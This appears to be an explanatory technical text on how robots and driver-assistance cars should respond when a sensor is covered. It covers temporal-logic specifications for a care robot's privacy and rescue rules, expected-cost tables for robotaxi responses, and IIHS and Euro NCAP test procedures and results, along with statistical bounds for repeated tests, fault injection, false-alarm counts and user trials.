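If a towel falls over the lens while the robot is carrying hot tea to the bedroom, the first rule requires it to put the tea down carefully before doing anything else. The fourth rule would have it continue to the bedroom, but the first rule takes priority.

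### Two rules in temporal logic

Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous, and a programmer will resolve the ambiguity by guessing. *Temporal logic*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, is a notation for stating precisely what must be true and when. Here, G means "always", F≤10 means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

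Take the rule that the robot must always tell the user within 10 seconds if something covers a needed sensor during operation. Let *c* mean that a sensor the robot needs is covered while it is operating, and *t* that the robot is telling the user. The rule is

G(*c* → F≤10 *t*).

While the towel stays on, *c* is true at every moment, so the formula requires the robot to tell the user at least once every 10 seconds. A sign that stays lit meets this requirement, but a robot that announces the problem aloud would have to repeat itself more than 100 times in 20 minutes. If the designers want only one announcement, they should define *c* as true only at the moment when the sensor becomes covered.

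They also have to define *t* as something the robot can control, such as playing a sound and showing a sign, because it can't guarantee that she hears the sound. *c* refers to the towel itself, but the software only has its detector's output. The software could respond correctly to every cover the detector reports and still break the rule whenever the detector misses one. A proof about the program therefore can't replace measurements of the detector.

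The other rule is that in privacy mode the robot must never record or send anything until the user ends the mode. Let *p* mean that privacy mode is on, *r* that the robot is recording, *s* that it is sending something, and *e* that the user ends the mode. Then

G(*p* → ((¬*r* ∧ ¬*s*) W *e*)).

W is the "weak until". It means the robot records and sends nothing until the user ends the mode, and that this continues indefinitely if she never does. An ordinary "until" would also require her to end it eventually, which the robot can't guarantee.

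The word "recording" also needs a definition. A bumper reading that the robot uses to avoid a chair and then immediately discards shouldn't count, but a floor plan built from bumper readings should, because it could show where she went while the camera was off.

### When privacy and rescue conflict

At 19:40 the woman hangs a towel over the lens and tells the robot to leave it there. At 19:52 the radar shows somebody lying on the bathroom floor. The robot asks whether she is all right and asks again 30 seconds later, but by 19:53 she has not answered.

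The specification also has a rescue rule, G(*u* → F≤10 *m*), where *u* means that two questions have gone unanswered and *m* means that the robot is sending the agreed message. Whenever *u* is true, the robot must send the message within 10 seconds. But sending it counts as *s*, which the privacy rule forbids until the woman ends privacy mode. She may be unconscious and unable to end it, in which case no program could obey both rules. A *model checker*, a tool that searches a system's possible states for violations, can find this contradiction before the robot is used.

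Rescue comes second in the order of precedence and privacy third, so the robot sends the message. That settles whether her daughter hears about the fall, but "rescue comes before privacy" could also justify switching on the camera, streaming video to her daughter or saving a recording for the ambulance crew. The designers should write a narrower exception into the privacy rule itself:

G(*p* → ((¬*r* ∧ (*s* → *m*)) W *e*)).

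The robot still may not record, and it may send only the agreed message. At 19:53 the woman's daughter learns that her mother may have fallen and hasn't answered two questions. The towel stays where it is and the camera stays off. If the woman was only scrubbing the floor with the radio on, her daughter has worried for nothing, but nobody has seen her mother undressed.

There is a case for letting the camera open at that point, because a picture might show whether the woman is bleeding. She could choose this in advance. Without her agreement, opening the camera seems hard to justify, since a neighbour with a key can also check on her. If she has decided, while able to make her own decisions, that the robot should never send a message, then *m* is never available and the specification should leave out the rescue rule for her.

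### Choosing a response by expected cost

A fixed order of rules works when the designers know what each rule protects. When a passenger covers a robotaxi's cabin camera, the company doesn't know whether anything is wrong. One way to choose a response is to score how bad each possible outcome would be, multiply each score by the outcome's probability under each response, and add up the results. The company then picks the response with the lowest total, called the *expected cost*.

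Let *p* now stand for the probability that a covering involves serious wrongdoing. The figures below are illustrative and measure harm in units of one minor annoyance. "Refuse" means ending the ride, and "alert" means calling the police.

| Response | Cost if innocent | Cost if guilty | Expected cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000*p* | below 0.33% |
| Ask | 2 | 402 | 2 + 400*p* | 0.33% to 5.6% |
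| Refuse | 20 | 100 | 20 + 80*p* | 5.6% to 23% |
| Alert | 50 | 0 | 50 − 50*p* | above 23% |

The expected loss from asking, for example, is 2 × (1 − *p*) + 402 × *p*, or 2 + 400*p*. The best choice changes where two options have equal expected losses. For continuing and asking, this happens when 1,000*p* = 2 + 400*p*, so *p* = 2/600, or 0.33%. The other boundaries are 18/320, or 5.6%, and 30/130, or 23%.

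In the earlier robotaxi example, asking has the lowest expected loss, about 14 units, when the figure is 2.9%. When it rises to 37.5% after a ban on covering, calling the police has the lowest expected loss. But the figure rose only because the ban deterred innocent riders, so a company could use its own penalty to justify calling the police.

The result also depends heavily on the costs. This table changes one assumption at a time.

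| Change | Cheapest at 2.9% | Effect on the other choices |
|---|---|---|
| An alert costs an innocent rider 5 units, not 50 | Alert | Refusing is never cheapest |
| An alert prevents only half the harm | Ask | Alerting is never cheapest |
| The wrongdoing is a hundredth as serious | Continue | Asking is cheapest only from 25% to 86% |

The first row shows why it matters who sets the costs. A company might count the few minutes its staff spend on a call but leave out the fright of an innocent passenger whom armed officers order out of the car. With a cost of 5 units, the lowest-cost response at 2.9% changes from a message on the screen to a police call. The second row is also realistic, since the police may arrive too late. If an alert prevents no more than 90% of the harm, ending the ride always costs less than an alert under these assumptions.

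A company can ask the rider first, then choose a response based on whether the rider answers. Suppose 90% of innocent riders answer but only 40% of guilty ones do. Of the 30 guilty and 999 innocent riders who covered the camera in the earlier example, 18 guilty and about 100 innocent ones don't answer. The probability of wrongdoing among the silent riders is therefore about 15%, and at that probability ending the ride has the lowest expected loss of the four responses, at about 32 units.

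That could leave 100 innocent people at the roadside, including some who were only asleep, so the company should check whether its list is missing an option, such as phoning the cabin. If a call does 5 units of harm when the rider is innocent and leaves 150 units when the rider is guilty, its expected harm is about 27 units, less than that of ending the ride.

People should have a say in how much weight a system gives to the errors that harm them. The woman with the towel bears most of the harm from both a missed fall and a needless message, so she can reasonably choose her own settings. Other road users bear much of the risk when a driver covers the camera in a Level 2 car, and they can't negotiate with the driver or the maker, so a regulator has to represent them. For robotaxis, a regulator could require companies to publish the weights they use, so that riders could object to the 5.

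Some harms should be left out of the calculation. Alerting an abusive partner that a woman has covered the camera could put her life in danger, but this would barely change an average over thousands of households. Banning the alert outright protects her better than assigning the harm a high number in a table. The calculation also doesn't apply to a robotaxi's outside cameras, because whether the car should stop doesn't depend on *p*.

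## How can the behaviour be tested?

A tester has to cover a real sensor and time the response to find out whether a machine follows its specification. IIHS, the American insurers' research body, and Euro NCAP publish detailed procedures for doing this in Level 2 cars. These procedures don't apply to robotaxis or home robots, so using them there is an extrapolation.

### Foil over the lens, cloth over the face

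IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes four tests in which the car loses its view of the driver. Foil covers the camera in two of them, and cloth covers the driver's face in the other two. In each pair, the cover goes on before the driver switches on the automation in one test and afterwards in the other.

The test driver watches the road throughout and keeps both hands on the wheel except while putting on the foil cover. A driver who looked away or let go might set off an ordinary distraction alert, and the testers then couldn't tell whether the car had detected the foil.

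The test with the camera covered beforehand works like this:

1. The driver covers the camera with black foil while the car is parked. Felt on the back of the foil protects the lens.
2. The driver reaches the speed limit, or 72 km/h on a test track, and holds it for at least 5 seconds.
3. The driver tries at least three times within 30 seconds to switch on the automation.
4. The car passes if the automation stays off. If it comes on, the car must begin an alert within 5 seconds.

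In the other foil test, the driver switches on the automation, waits at least 5 seconds and then covers the lens with one hand. If the driver can't reach it, a colleague in the passenger seat covers it instead. The car must start an alert within 10 seconds. Switching off silently doesn't appear to be enough, since the driver might not realise they have to steer.

In the other two tests, the driver wears a baseball cap draped with cheesecloth, which hides the face but is thin enough for the driver to see through. The time limits are the same. These tests are a useful addition because the lens stays clear and still receives light, so a car that checks only for a black picture would fail them.

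IIHS runs each test three times and counts the worst result. Between runs, the driver gets out, locks and unlocks the car and powers it up again, presumably so that one run doesn't affect the next.

IIHS also checks whether the car detects a driver looking down, first with the eyes alone and then with the whole head. The car gets credit for either ability only if it passes both foil tests and at least one of the cloth tests, so even excellent eye tracking earns no credit if the car doesn't notice when foil defeats it.

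Such a car can still earn credit for detecting that the driver's hands are off the wheel. In this test, the driver holds a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS then repeats the test with a weight strapped to the wheel to imitate a hand. A car that passes both versions gets a "marginal" grade for driver monitoring, the third of four grades. That grade adds 15 penalty points, but a car with up to 29 points still gets an overall grade of "acceptable", so a buyer who looks only at the overall grade could miss the failure.

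### What IIHS found in 2024

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports results for 14 systems from nine makers. IIHS rated one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor.

Ford's two systems alerted the driver immediately when the testers covered the lens or the driver's face. BMW's system reacted to neither, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-facing camera. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both got a marginal grade for driver monitoring because their systems detected hands off the wheel, so BMW evidently got no credit for its camera.

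Ford's systems were still among the 11 that IIHS rated poor. They received 50 penalty points in the category that covers seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure warnings, which was enough on its own for a poor rating. The overall rating is therefore a bad guide to how a car responds to tape on its camera, and buyers who care about this need the separate results.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. IIHS's ratings page lists only the same 14 systems, all in cars from the 2024 model year or earlier, and its news items from May to October 2026 don't announce any new safeguard ratings. Makers can change how a system responds to a covered lens with a software update, so BMW may have fixed the problem since. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall.

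### What happens after the alert

In the foil test, IIHS requires an alert that signals the start of an escalation, but the testers stop once the alert begins and don't check whether stronger responses follow. A car that chimes after nine seconds could therefore pass even if it then keeps steering for an hour.

IIHS tests the escalation separately, with the camera uncovered. The driver looks down at the wheel and holds the foam block in both hands. For a good grade, the car must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it must add a third kind or begin to slow down. IIHS also looks for three emergency measures:

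- **Slowdown.** Within 35 seconds, the car begins slowing to a stop or to no more than 16 km/h.
- **Emergency call.** The car contacts the emergency services or a helpline.
- **Lockout.** The driver can't use the automation again until they have switched the car off and on. The car must keep steering until the driver has taken over.

The testers end the run once the car has slowed by 16 km/h. They ask the manufacturer about the call and the lockout instead of testing them. Only General Motors' system had all three measures (the slowdown, the call and the lockout). Five systems had two, five had one and three had none. Lexus's Teammate alerted the driver after 4 seconds and began slowing down after 16 seconds.

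A better foil test would leave the foil over the camera and record the car's whole response. It would need a different pass criterion, because an emergency call is appropriate when the driver may be unconscious, but not when the driver is steering attentively with the camera covered. If the driver takes the wheel when asked, the car should hand over control, keep the automatic steering off and not call anyone.

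If the car keeps steering and relies on its steering wheel sensor, the testers should also measure how much later it detects a distracted driver. The American Automobile Association's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) gives a rough idea of the delay. Four researchers drove four cars on a California toll road with their hands off the wheel and their eyes down. Two cars monitored the driver with a camera, and two used only the steering wheel. The cars with cameras alerted the driver about 50 seconds sooner on average, and a car travels 1.4 kilometres in that time at the test speed of 101 km/h.

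Of the two wheel-based cars, the Tesla Model 3 gave an alert after 37 to 39 seconds each time, while the Hyundai Santa Fe took from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. These were 2020 and 2021 models, and nobody covered a camera, so the results only suggest what a car might lose by relying on steering-wheel sensing when its camera is blocked.

### Sunglasses, face masks and a hand on the wheel

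Euro NCAP relies more on the maker's own evidence. The maker submits a technical dossier at least two months before testing, and a laboratory then checks a sample of its claims.

The July version of Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes a *degraded* driver monitoring system, which might lose track of the eyes but still follow the head, from a *non-functional* one, which has stopped working entirely. Very dark sunglasses might degrade a system, while tape over its only camera would make it non-functional.

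The protocol also requires the system to keep working when the driver has a beard, a face mask or lightly tinted glasses. The system may stop working because of very dark sunglasses, a hat, hair over the eyes, thick eyelash makeup or a hand at the top of the wheel, but the car must inform the driver within ten seconds. An audible warning need only sound once per journey, but a visual warning must stay on or reappear every ten minutes for as long as the problem lasts.

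Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes some of these obstructions in its tests. Whenever the laboratory checks a warning or an intervention, the driver wears one of four accessories: a cap with a large peak, a close-fitting hat without a brim, very dark sunglasses or a face mask. The procedure requires a random choice, so a carmaker can't prepare for only one.

The test of a non-functional system applies to cameras in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. The driver grips the top of the wheel so that their hand blocks the camera's view for at least ten seconds. If the camera is elsewhere, such as above the mirror, the laboratory can skip this test unless the maker has declared that some other obstruction stops the system. The procedure doesn't include taping over the lens.

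Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) requires that drivers be unable to turn on combined speed and steering assistance when something, such as tape, completely blocks the driver monitoring. If the assistance is already on, it must switch off within ten seconds and stay off until the monitoring returns.

This rule is stricter than the IIHS test, which a car can pass by giving an alert. Tesla's manuals suggest its cars might respond to tape by checking the steering wheel and carrying on, which would not meet the rule. But the rule is only a condition for earning 20 of the 200 points in Euro NCAP's separate grading of assistance systems. It also seems not to cover degraded systems, so a car that can track the driver's head but not their eyes may keep steering.

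The ten-second limit could cause harm if the steering stopped without warning. Euro NCAP gives extra points for a sound or vibration when a blocked sensor reduces the assistance, but doesn't require one. A laboratory could easily check both that the steering stops in time and that the driver gets a clear signal first.

### Blocking the outside sensors

Euro NCAP tests the perception sensors of Level 2 cars more thoroughly. The laboratory blocks each sensor in turn before the car starts, while the car is moving with the assistance off, and while the assistance is on. It repeats the tests with half of each camera's or lidar's view covered. The maker must predict the effect of each blockage beforehand.

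Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025) specifies a dark, opaque sheet fixed to the outside of the windscreen to block the front camera, and a 20-centimetre square of foam to block the front radar. The foam weakens the radar signal by about 50 decibels, leaving roughly 1/100,000 of its power. When the car is already moving, the cover must go on within two seconds. It must also stay steady so that the car's blockage detector doesn't reset. These tests resemble someone taping over a sensor more than mud building up over an hour.

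A car earns most of the points if the assistance will not start after a two-minute drive, or switches off within two minutes of the sensor being blocked. It gets the rest for displaying a warning within five minutes. The laboratory runs the test at 30 km/h or less, but at 110 km/h a car would travel 3.7 kilometres in two minutes with its camera covered. The limit is tolerable only because a driver should be watching the road, so it would be a poor standard for a robotaxi.

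The maker can instead declare that the car works equally well without the sensor, which the laboratory must then confirm. With the sensor still covered, the laboratory either drives the car towards a stationary target at the highest speed at which the car previously avoided a crash, or repeats the steering test. This is the right way to test a system that carries on as normal, and a home robot's maker could copy it. If the maker claims that a robot vacuum can clean with its camera shutter closed, a tester can close the shutter and count how many chairs the vacuum hits.

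Together, these blocking tests are worth 25 of the 200 points. A car needs 160 for the top grade, so it could fail them all and still earn it if it did very well elsewhere.

### How much three clean runs prove

IIHS's three runs easily catch a system that never reacts, but they are much weaker evidence about one that usually does. Suppose a system fails to react to a covered lens with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. Its chance of passing *n* runs in a row is

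(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the system fails 20% of the time, its chance of passing all three tests is 0.8³, or 51%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that passes three runs. The usual choice is the 95% bound, the failure rate at which three clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)³ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. A system that passes all three runs could therefore still miss the foil more than half the time.

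To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 5%, a laboratory needs n runs without a failure, where 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, it needs 59 runs. A bound of 1% takes 299.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 3 runs | Chance of passing 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 55% |
| 5% | 86% | 5% |
| 20% | 51% | 0.0002% |

The first row shows a drawback of requiring 59 perfect runs, because a system that fails only once in 100 attempts would be rejected nearly half the time. The laboratory can instead do 93 runs and allow one failure, which keeps the upper bound at 5% but raises that system's chance of passing to 76%.

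These figures assume that the runs represent the conditions in which people will use the car. Repeating one test 59 times with the same foil on the same sunny road reveals almost nothing about how the car would respond to a white cloth at dusk. IIHS tests only in dry weather and daylight, and avoids driving into a low sun. Euro NCAP's driver monitoring tests also avoid direct sun from ahead or behind. These limits make results easier to compare between cars, but they exclude the glare that often blinds a cabin camera.

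Physical tests on that scale would be slow and expensive for a ratings programme. A laboratory could keep its three runs to catch gross failures and require the maker to supply a larger set of results from varied conditions, including the failed runs.

### Simulated faults

A maker can do most of those runs without a car or a towel by *fault injection*, which means feeding faulty data to the real software and recording what it does. For the care robot specified earlier, engineers could record ordinary video from its camera and digitally add a cover. They could also simulate a frozen picture, a dead camera or a stuck shutter switch.

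Difficult cases often combine several conditions, such as a towel falling over the lens while the robot is lifting someone in poor light. Suppose the tests cover five kinds of obstruction, four activities, three light levels, and radar on or off. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, and running each 59 times would take 7,080 runs. At two minutes per run, with the robot's longer timers sped up, ten computers could finish in about a day. Each run should use a different room or towel position, since identical runs would add nothing.

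A program can check the logs against the rules in the specification, such as notifying the user within 10 seconds. The engineers should also simulate a fall in privacy mode and confirm that the robot sends the agreed message while its camera stays off.

Simulated towels may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so the engineers need to repeat some of the combinations physically, including the most dangerous. A weighted dummy can replace the person being lifted. If somebody drops a towel over the lens while the dummy is halfway out of the chair, the robot should lower the dummy gently. If the robot detects real towels less often than simulated ones, the simulation results are too optimistic, and the engineers have to correct the simulation and run it again.

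### Counting false alarms

None of IIHS's driver monitoring tests measures how often a car gives an alert when the camera is clear and the driver is attentive, so a car that sounded an alert every few seconds, whatever the driver did, could pass them all.

During a drive on public roads, Euro NCAP's test driver notes any irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while the driver is looking at the road. Euro NCAP may withhold points if the problem is serious, but the procedure sets no numerical limit.

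Testers could set an upper bound on the false-alarm rate by leaving the sensor uncovered for a long time. If false alarms happen independently at an average rate *r*, the chance of none in a time *T* is e^(−*rT*). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so if a system has no false alarms in *T* hours, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*T* per hour.

To show that its robot falsely reports that its camera is covered less than once a month, a maker needs about three months of operation without a false report. It could collect this by putting robots in 14 homes for a week each. Some homes will be harder than others, perhaps because a lamp flickers or a cat sleeps against the lens, so the maker should publish the result for the worst home as well as the average.

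The robot must use the same settings in this trial as in the towel tests. Otherwise the maker could set the detector to be very sensitive when testers cover the lens and much less sensitive when they count false alarms.

### Checking what the covered machine records

Neither IIHS's foil test nor Euro NCAP's blocking tests check whether a car responds to a covered camera by collecting information in some other way. For a home robot, whether it does so may matter as much as whether it detects a towel over its camera.

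A laboratory can test whether a robot uses its other sensors to record what a user has tried to hide. A tester covers the camera, reads out an invented sentence and holds up an unusual pattern where a second camera might see it. The laboratory then searches the robot's memory, its network traffic and the maker's servers for the sentence and the pattern, which are chosen to be easy to recognise. The maker has to cooperate, because encryption would hide the contents of the traffic. Without the maker's help, the laboratory could measure only how much data the robot sends, which would probably reveal a video stream but not a short text describing what the user was doing.

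The testers should repeat the test after a power cut, a lost internet connection and a software update, and after letting the towel slip off. A robot that passes under normal conditions may still restart with its camera on.

### Trials with users

The test drivers at IIHS and Euro NCAP know what the car is supposed to do. Ordinary users may miss a message or misunderstand it, so makers also need to test with people who haven't read the specification.

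The trial has to give participants a reason to cover the camera without asking them to undress. A maker could give them a secret to keep in a furnished laboratory, like the surprise party in the Indiana University experiment. Once a participant has covered the lens, a researcher asks three questions:

- Is the robot recording anything?
- What would it do if you fell now?
- Who will find out that you covered the camera?

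The calculation for foil tests applies to these answers too. If all 30 participants answer correctly, the true share of people who misunderstand could still be as high as 9.5%. If three answer incorrectly, it could be as high as about 24%. The trial should include people with poor sight or hearing and report their results separately, since the overall result could be good even if none of the deaf participants noticed a spoken message.

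Some problems appear only after weeks of use. Participants may stop reading the robot's messages, or give up covering the camera because the robot asks too many questions. A longer trial in people's homes could measure both. It should include relatives who receive alerts, to find out whether they still respond after several of them.

Trials with drivers should begin in a simulator, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Researchers could block the simulated camera, have the car alert the driver and hand back the steering, and put a bend in the road a few seconds later. They would measure how soon the driver takes the wheel and whether the car leaves its lane. Comparing several versions of the alert would show which one gets drivers to take the wheel fastest.

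### Letting people try to cheat

AAA asked its researchers to evade the driver monitoring as well as trigger it. They varied their steering, head movements and gaze, but used no tools and didn't cover the cameras. On average, camera-based systems allowed more than two minutes of simulated distraction between alerts, and wheel-based systems allowed more than five.

In three of the four cars, the researchers evaded the monitoring for longer at night than they had during the day. AAA attributes the increase to practice. Darkness probably wasn't the cause, since it had made no notable difference in the other tests. A single afternoon of testing may therefore underestimate how well an owner could learn to evade the monitoring in a month.

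To test how a system responds to covered sensors, its maker could give testers several days, the published rules and a reward for each weakness they find. Each tester should have a realistic goal. One might try to read a phone while driving with the cabin camera taped over. Another could play a controlling partner who uses the app to try to find out when somebody covered the home robot's camera. On a closed track, a third could tape over a robotaxi's outside camera while a colleague sits inside and times how long it takes to get help.

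The maker should add every successful trick to the simulated tests and rerun the whole set before releasing each software update, because an update can bring back a weakness that an earlier one removed.
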